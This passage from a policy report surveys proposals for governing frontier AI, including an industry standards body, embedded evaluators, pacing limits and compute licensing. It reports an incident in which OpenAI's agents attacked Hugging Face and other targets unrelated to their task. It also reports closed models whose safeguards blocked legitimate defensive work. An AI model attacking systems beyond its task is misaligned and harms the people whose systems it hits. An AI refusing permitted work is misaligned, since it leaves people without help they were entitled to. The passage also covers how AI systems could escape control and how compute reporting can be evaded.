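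American electricity regulation may be a better precedent for Hassabis's plan, because it moved from voluntary rules to compulsory ones. The industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation in 1968, and for decades utilities followed its standards by choice. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress passed a law in 2005 that let a federal regulator approve and enforce the standards, and they became compulsory in 2007. Most Canadian provinces have also adopted them, so an American-led industry standard can be adopted in another country. But it took a major blackout and almost four more years to make the standards compulsory, and Hassabis hoped for something quicker.

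### Endorsements and objections

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, and he told Axios that he wanted the body operating "before year-end". The administration had just restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without an established procedure, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call". A company that fears sudden restrictions like these may well prefer a fixed test with known rules.

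Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, as did the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box also supported it. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, supported it too, although he generally opposes technology regulation. He thought an industry body would be better than direct government regulation. Support was broad partly because people could back the plan whether they wanted a real regulator or hoped to avoid one.

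Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC has explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them. Congress could choose another supervisor for AI, because it has given similar powers to the regulators of futures trading and electricity, though Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with them. Whichever agency it chose, Congress would probably need to pass a new law before a private body could keep a model off the market.

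Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. His objection is compatible with Hassabis's plan. The plan's weakest point is the voluntary stage, because a company that skips testing gains up to a month on its rivals. Companies that submit their models would then have their own reason to want a law requiring tests, but only if they expected it soon.

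Other critics rejected self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called it "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, described the plan as a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead whatever the harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted government authority behind any standards. It argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies should not write the rules that bind them when they might benefit from weak oversight. The group also said developers had retreated from some of their own safety commitments over the previous year.

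Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations accepted the FINRA model but wanted to change its funding. They compared industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and that neutral sources fund the work of defining what counts as safe. They also wanted guaranteed access to models, since a company that can refuse access can control what an examiner finds. Both changes would make the body more credible, but the companies would be paying for an organisation they had much less influence over.

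### The joint standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal.

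By then the government had largely dropped out of the plan. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new AI regulation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

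The companies provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). That could be useful because an auditor can check whether a company ran a particular test before launch, but can't check a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

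The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. 李 reports that they wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, but that nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work. CAISI was in a weak position to argue because its director had resigned in July after about three months in the job.

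The companies seem to have wanted credibility with both American parties, judging by the candidates for SAFA's leading posts. The working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

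SAFA copies FINRA's funding and staffing but lacks the law that makes FINRA effective. No company would have to join, no agency would approve the rules, and an expelled member could keep selling its models. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the enforcement powers were still undefined. SAFA might gain some force if large customers, insurers or government departments insisted on buying only models it had certified, or if a legislature later wrote its standards into law. Until then, it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was supposed to check, as the UN's scientific panel had said the existing system does.

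Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry also feared that the three companies would use the standards to keep out competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

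SAFA would be an American organisation with no foreign members and no link to the UN. It could still affect other countries, because under OpenAI's September plan national industry bodies would help write international standards, and SAFA would be the obvious American one. By early December 2026, the three companies had not announced its launch, chief executive or membership rules.

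## Anthropic's proposals for testing, a coalition of democracies and a verifiable slowdown

Anthropic, the third company behind SAFA, makes the Claude models and has asked for outside testing since 2023. Its co-founder Jack Clark addressed the UN Security Council on 18 July of that year, at the meeting where Guterres listed possible models for a UN body on AI. In remarks he published as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark said the world could not leave AI's development "solely to private sector actors". He said people could misuse AI, since a model that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon. He also called AI unpredictable, because its developers did not fully understand it. Only a few companies had the computers, data and money to build such systems, he said, so they knew far more about them than any government did.

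Clark asked governments to invest in testing AI for dangerous abilities and safety flaws. In 2023 they had no standards or agreed best practices for such tests, so they had little basis for holding companies to account. He warned that any failed approach to regulation would "start with grand policy ideas" that were not supported by good measurements. The warning fits OpenAI's proposal, made two months earlier, for an IAEA for superintelligence, though Clark did not mention it.

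Shared testing is a much smaller request than an agency. Governments can develop a test together, publish the method and each use it at home, without signing a treaty or admitting foreign inspectors. But without a law, nobody has the right to demand a model for testing, and a bad result has no consequences. An agency could have the power to demand models and act on the results, though it would need the tests first. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within four months of Clark's speech, which met part of his request.

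Clark also worried about power, writing in his introduction to the published speech that solving AI safety might not mean much if a few companies ended up with too much of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more about power among countries, but there he wants one group of countries to be well ahead of the rest.

### Amodei's case for leading first

Amodei set out this argument in October 2024 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually the adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than competing. Amodei compared this with Atoms for Peace.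 However, Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to help set up the agency he proposed, and a country does not have to be a democracy to join the IAEA.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that nearly matched the best American models, Amodei wrote an essay defending export controls. He argued that China could match the United States only if it got millions of advanced chips. Without them, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while, and they might be able to make that lead last.

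Anthropic made this its official position. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for the company, told senators that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. In May 2026 the company published *2028* (2026), a paper on how the competition between the two countries might turn out. The paper calls it "essential" for the democracies to stay ahead and says they should use their advantage in compute when they negotiate.

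This strategy leaves a body open to all UN members with little to do. The coalition works by giving its members chips that others cannot have, while a UN agency would include China and Russia from the start. If that agency also promised AI technology to every country that accepted inspections, as the NPT does with civilian nuclear technology, countries would have less reason to join the coalition. The two could coexist if the UN body dealt only with science or common testing methods, but they would conflict over anything involving access to chips.

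### A pause that rivals could check

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also worried about the speed of its own work, as Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro explained on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In a recurring test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark did not think full recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but they thought it could arrive before most institutions were ready.

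They argued that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic "urging an industrywide pause" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Scientific American was closer to the text when it described the proposal as saying that companies should be ready to slow down.

A pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a fairly weak promise, because Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a commitment,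 and any one of those developers could release it by refusing to slow down or pause.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would change who leads without giving the world any more say. A joint pause would also be hard to police. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and that its inputs have many ordinary uses. A company that secretly kept training could also take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and doubted that the race could slow down.

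Favaro and Clark chose the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases and kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. They did this without the UN or an international agency, which was possible because only two countries had to agree. Similarly, an agreement on AI between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, since they hold most of the computing power.

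The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. Anthropic also conceded that such systems had taken decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei's own proposal that month, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was that the United States should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The United States could do this without waiting for China. He compared frontier models with aeroplanes, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA has approved the design, and the agency can ground planes already in service.

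Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release, although reversing it would do little about an open model that people had already downloaded. The law would limit this power to the four risks and protect developers against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Developers would also have to guard their model weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

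Anthropic thus asked for the kind of approval power that OpenAI ruled out for its international standards three months later. Anthropic's plan is firmer than Hassabis's, because it has no voluntary stage, but narrower than what some critics of the industry want. Amodei favored a narrow plan because he had found with Anthropic's own safety policy that rules written in advance could easily put 95% of the compliance work into requirements that turned out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. This problem would be worse for an international agency, because a company can rewrite its policy in a week, while Congress takes much longer and a treaty with dozens of members takes longer still.

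The FAA's record shows why it matters who does the testing. The agency lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the plane's flight-control software and that the FAA's oversight had been far too weak. Amodei's plan would avoid part of this problem by having outsiders run the tests, either at a government agency or at private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He did not specify who would choose and pay a private tester. If the developer does both, the tester has a reason to be lenient.

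AI testers also have less experience to draw on than aircraft engineers, who have learned from a century of accidents. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that most of what would make OpenAI's framework from the same period work "has yet to be built", including measurement methods, threshold definitions and organisations to do the assessing. Anthropic's plan also needs all of these.

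The aviation comparison is also limited as a guide to international coordination. Aircraft manufacturers come forward to regulators because they want to sell planes, so an aviation regulator doesn't have to search for secret factories the way the IAEA must search for secret enrichment plants. Like Hassabis's plan, an aviation-style regulator would miss models that a government builds for its own army. Amodei accepted that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not describe those measures or mention the IAEA, because he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". Waiting is especially risky for international controls, given how slowly governments negotiated the nuclear ones.

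### The coalition in 2026

The international part of Amodei's June essay updates the entente. Democracies would form a coalition and make membership "more and more attractive" and staying out less attractive. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety standards, so that companies could follow one set of rules and regulators could learn from one another. They would also share AI's economic benefits, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and reject its use for repression. The coalition would have no authority over its members' affairs. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

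Only the common safety standards resemble the IAEA's work. The promise of mutual defence makes the coalition look more like a military alliance, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes that objection in its title. Amodei's essay gives the United Nations no role.

Members of the coalition would also have to meet a political condition that the NPT does not impose. A dictatorship can be in good standing under the NPT as long as inspectors can account for its nuclear material. Amodei is stricter because he fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, which a safety inspection would not prevent. But governments that expect to fail the political test have no reason to accept the safety test. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) called Amodei's case for a power to block dangerous models important, but criticised the coalition.

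Amodei repeated his call for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in Evian that month. The timing was awkward because Washington had placed restrictions on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, could not guarantee access for the coalition's members.

During the summer, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter calling for cooperation beyond a coalition of democracies. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that the signatories had not defined the mechanisms.

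### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei proposed some mechanisms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

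He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. If a slowdown gave them even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but not to stop training models.

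The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

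Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and wanted governments to require it of the other companies. Embedded evaluators fill a gap in the aviation model because they can see how a company uses an AI system before release, when the system may already be helping to build the next one. They are also the closest thing in any of these companies' plans to the IAEA inspectors who spend much of the year inside reprocessing plants. But those inspectors work under an agreement that binds the state, while a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators until a law requires it to admit them. An evaluator in San Francisco also cannot reassure the Chinese government unless Chinese officials trust the evaluator or have their own person there.

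Amodei made the third step depend on the size of the American lead. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), a critical reply to the essay, describes Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei feared that if they slowed more, those projects would take the lead with less care for safety, and China could dominate democracies militarily.

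Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up in nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the Chinese catch up in eighteen months, during which the Americans make nine months' worth of progress. Either way, the Americans can delay their progress by nine months before they lose their lead. On these figures, the United States would need a longer lead or an agreement with China to get Amodei's extra year or two. The delay would be somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them down too.

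Amodei wanted both the longer lead and the agreement. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He took his case to the UN Security Council later that month.

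On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Anthropic also announced delays to some of its own work.

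Amodei's international step became shorter and firmer. He now described it as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' statement in June that the world should have the option of a pause. He may have meant that a pause is infeasible only while nobody can verify it. But he also thought a pause undesirable, on the grounds that AI has great benefits, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, and that he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

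### Leading China while negotiating with it

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan also reports the reactions of three Chinese researchers in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei admitted that a slowdown would need China's cooperation but wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Although the complaint is partly propaganda, it describes the proposal accurately.

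Some critics outside China made a similar point. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". But the Soviet Union signed arms treaties with a president who had called it an evil empire. The terms China would have to accept are a more serious obstacle. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

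Whether a deal would do that depends on what it limits. Suppose American developers stand at 100 on an agreed scale of capability and Chinese developers at 90, and each gains 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year would keep the gap at 10 points for as long as the agreement lasted. Under a ceiling of 110, the Americans would reach the limit in six months and the Chinese would draw level six months later. The United States would therefore prefer a speed limit and China a ceiling. The NPT also preserved an existing gap, which is partly why India has stayed out of it, and China is in a much stronger position than India was.

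Anthropic answers that the lead makes a slowdown possible. A country that is barely ahead cannot give up any time, and one that has fallen behind has little to offer in a negotiation. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Part 2 adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a good argument for slowing down a little without waiting for Beijing, but a weaker one for the third step, because export controls help in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something. Salib wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep the controls whatever happens, so he has to offer China something else, and so far he has mainly offered lower risks for everyone.

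Bauschard doubts that a large lead would be safe. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that advanced AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that whichever country builds it first will control it.

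Other critics object to Anthropic's part in the race. The company says that if it leads, it can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that being ahead also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He does not think its chief executive should be the one to set the pace.

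In early December, Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred a broader set of measures, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The United States could adopt all three without China's consent.

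## Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Chinese developers

The export controls and limits on distillation that Amodei wants would significantly hurt other AI companies. Nvidia sells the chips those controls cover, and American developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. Hugging Face's business is sharing models, and Meta for years released its best ones for free, so both have reason to distrust plans built around a few closed laboratories. Microsoft's views are closer to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in 2024 it described in some detail how international checks might work.

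### Microsoft's plan for licensed computing

In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from governments' cyberattacks. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was behind them. Smith compared its role with the IAEA's, six years before OpenAI also drew on the IAEA. Governments never negotiated the treaty. Microsoft opened an office for UN affairs in 2020, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, later joined the UN's advisory body on AI in a personal capacity.

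In October 2023 Microsoft brought specialists on aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial institutions to its campus in Redmond. It published their case studies with its own proposals in *Global Governance* (2024). Smith and Crampton concluded that identifying which of these institutions' functions AI needed mattered more than deciding which institution AI most resembled, so they borrowed from each.

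Microsoft borrowed aviation's division of labour, in which an international body sets the standards and states enforce them. From finance, it took the Financial Action Task Force's peer reviews and, because the 2008 crisis had happened despite the existing rules, the Financial Stability Board's monitoring for new risks. It took two ideas from the IAEA, checking declarations in several independent ways and giving states technical help in return for accepting safeguards. The book says the IAEA requires its members to accept safeguards, but that duty comes from the NPT.

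Under Microsoft's own plan, the AI safety institutes would first agree on tests and on a threshold for "highly capable" models. A developer would have to notify its home government before training a model above the threshold. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to know their customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules, and report any that bought enough compute for such a model. Governments would then share and match the reports. If a cloud company reported a very large customer but no developer had notified its government, officials would know which customer to investigate.

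The matching could fail if a developer spread its purchases. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could buy 3 × 10^25 FLOP from each of four cloud companies and exceed it with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but none of the four would have sold enough to file a report. Splitting a training run this way is slow and awkward, and governments could catch it by collecting reports on smaller purchases and adding them up. Governments would also have to agree on the threshold. When Microsoft wrote, the American threshold was 10^26 FLOP and the European one was 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP was reportable in the EU but not in the United States. President Trump revoked the order that set the American threshold in January 2025.

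Later, governments could require safety tests before a developer trained or released such a model, and other countries could recognise the approval. Cloud companies would need a licence from their home government and could serve only developers with the necessary approval. This licensing system would be much stricter than the standards OpenAI proposed in September 2026, but it would have no international inspectors. Microsoft wanted home governments to do the supervising because many countries would worry that outside inspectors might leak sensitive information. Other countries would have to trust the American government's word about American laboratories, which is the kind of trust that IAEA inspections are supposed to make unnecessary.

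Microsoft also has an interest in the outcome because it is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. A licence would burden Microsoft less than it would burden a small competitor. The cross-check works only when the developer and the cloud company are separate firms, because a laboratory that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does, would be confirming its own report.

Microsoft's public statements in 2026 were less specific. When Hassabis proposed his standards body in a July essay, Nadella (2026) called the essay "important" and wrote that the aim was innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". His short post did not mention compulsory tests or other countries. Suleyman has gone further on what Microsoft would do. Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, which summarises a Bloomberg interview,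 reports that he wanted independent audits and government involvement, and that Microsoft would withhold a superintelligence until the company had proved it could control the system.

### Musk's referee

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has been calling for oversight longer than most of his competitors. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain that November, he said he wanted a "third-party referee" that could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. Such a referee could monitor companies, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear programmes, but unlike the body OpenAI proposed, it could not forbid any of their work. In 2024 he supported a California bill, later vetoed, that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic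 harm.

Musk supported Hassabis in 2026 even though, as Kahn notes, he had helped to found OpenAI, and later xAI, partly because he feared that Google would control extremely powerful AI. xAI has been more selective about actual rules, signing only the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models in July 2025. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code.

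### Nvidia and the control of chips

Any system that tracks compute, including Microsoft's, must locate advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects much of the reasoning behind such a system. In Paris in June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang thought that developers who wanted AI to be safe should work in the open, where others could check their work. In January 2026 he said that predictions of doom were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer, and that chief executives who asked governments for regulation had a conflict of interest.

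Huang has a conflict of interest too, since slower AI development would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. He may still be right about the others, but outsiders can learn little about AI risk from the industry's dispute over it, because nearly everyone involved would gain from being believed.

He has opposed export controls just as firmly, calling them a failure in May 2025 because they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market roughly in half and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If he is right, the controls also make any future inspection system weaker, because an agency that counted chips would get most of its information from a few suppliers and would miss chips from a separate Chinese supply chain that did not report to it. The counterargument is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and that the controls gave the United States more time.

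Nvidia has also resisted building controls into the chips themselves. When members of Congress proposed that advanced chips should report their location, and some people suggested a remote off switch, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August 2025 that "kill switches" and hidden access would be a gift to hackers. His argument is strong against an off switch, since anyone who stole the means to use it could shut down hospitals and banks, but it is weaker against a chip that only reports its approximate location. Nvidia conceded some of this in practice, because by December 2025 it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The software helps honest owners keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

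### Meta's case for open models

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg defended publishing the weights of Meta's models. He argued that outsiders can examine open models and find their flaws, that customers do not depend on a supplier that can raise prices or change the rules, and that power is not concentrated in a few companies. He thought that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. He also argued that large institutions could stop criminals who used an open model, because the institutions would have the same model and far more computing power.

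This last argument works better for some dangers than for others. A bank with more compute than its attacker can find and fix holes in its software first. More compute helps less against a new virus, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even after somebody has designed it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against licensing. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research would strengthen the large companies, and he accused some of them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. LeCun has since left Meta but kept his view. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports on his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, framing it with the argument that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries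 to rely on.

Meta has become more cautious about openness, but not much more supportive of regulation. In February 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that could substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it approached superintelligence. The same month, the company refused to sign the European code, saying it went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. Zuckerberg and Huang both opposed new rules in 2026, before the White House plan for a public-private standards body collapsed.

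### Hugging Face and the July attack

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a committee of Congress in June 2023 that open research makes companies more accountable and spreads AI's economic gains among many small firms. When he briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he described a much more concrete example, an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems.

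The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delangue's staff first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The team instead used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Delangue concluded that the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better tools than defenders, and a few firms and countries have better tools than everyone else.

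The episode is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders when they need them, but weaker evidence for open models in general. The makers of closed models could approve trusted security teams in advance, which would have solved this problem, although a small company might struggle to get approved. An attacker could also have used GLM 5.2. But the agents that did the damage ran on closed, unreleased models inside one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, so keeping the weights private did not contain the models.

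Delangue, who advocates open models, supports some international rules. He wants global standards for monitoring and for disclosing incidents, with a duty to share the full trace (the complete record of what an agent did). He is asking for more than OpenAI, whose agents attacked him. OpenAI's standards would let each government decide whether companies have to report anything.

### Would inspections entrench the largest laboratories?

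Developers of open models mainly object that an AI inspectorate would protect the companies it was supposed to control. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. Large laboratories would also influence the inspectorate, because inspectors would learn their trade at a handful of them, hire from them and write tests that fit the way they work. Rules that assume a developer can monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model would suit laboratories that run their models on their own servers, but would amount to a ban on open models, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot promise to do either.

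Supporters of inspection reply that the rules can exempt models below a threshold, as both OpenAI's 2023 proposal and Hassabis's plan do. As a rough estimate, if a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The start-up with $10 million could afford only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP even if it spent everything on one run, so its models would fall well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

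An exemption for developers below a threshold is enough for most small companies and universities. It does not help the developers of the strongest open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones and would cross any useful threshold. Exempt developers would also still face some paperwork, because somebody has to confirm that they are below the threshold. The IAEA's small quantities protocol led to a similar problem, since the agency can no longer draw conclusions about the states that kept the old version.

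Another reason to treat powerful open models more strictly, unrelated to protecting incumbents, is that users can strip out their safeguards and nobody can recall them. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said in October 2026 that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). That is too sweeping, since a weak open model is less dangerous than a strong closed one, and Constantin notes that Amodei's position is narrower. But if an open and a closed model are equally capable of helping to make a weapon, a mistake with the open one is permanent, so a test before its release has to catch more.

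The worry about influence is harder to address with a threshold. Hassabis offered open-source developers seats on his board, which would help, but SAFA's first assessments were expected to leave out Meta and many open developers. They would avoid some trouble for now, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could set the tests that everyone else has to pass later.

### What Chinese developers have signed

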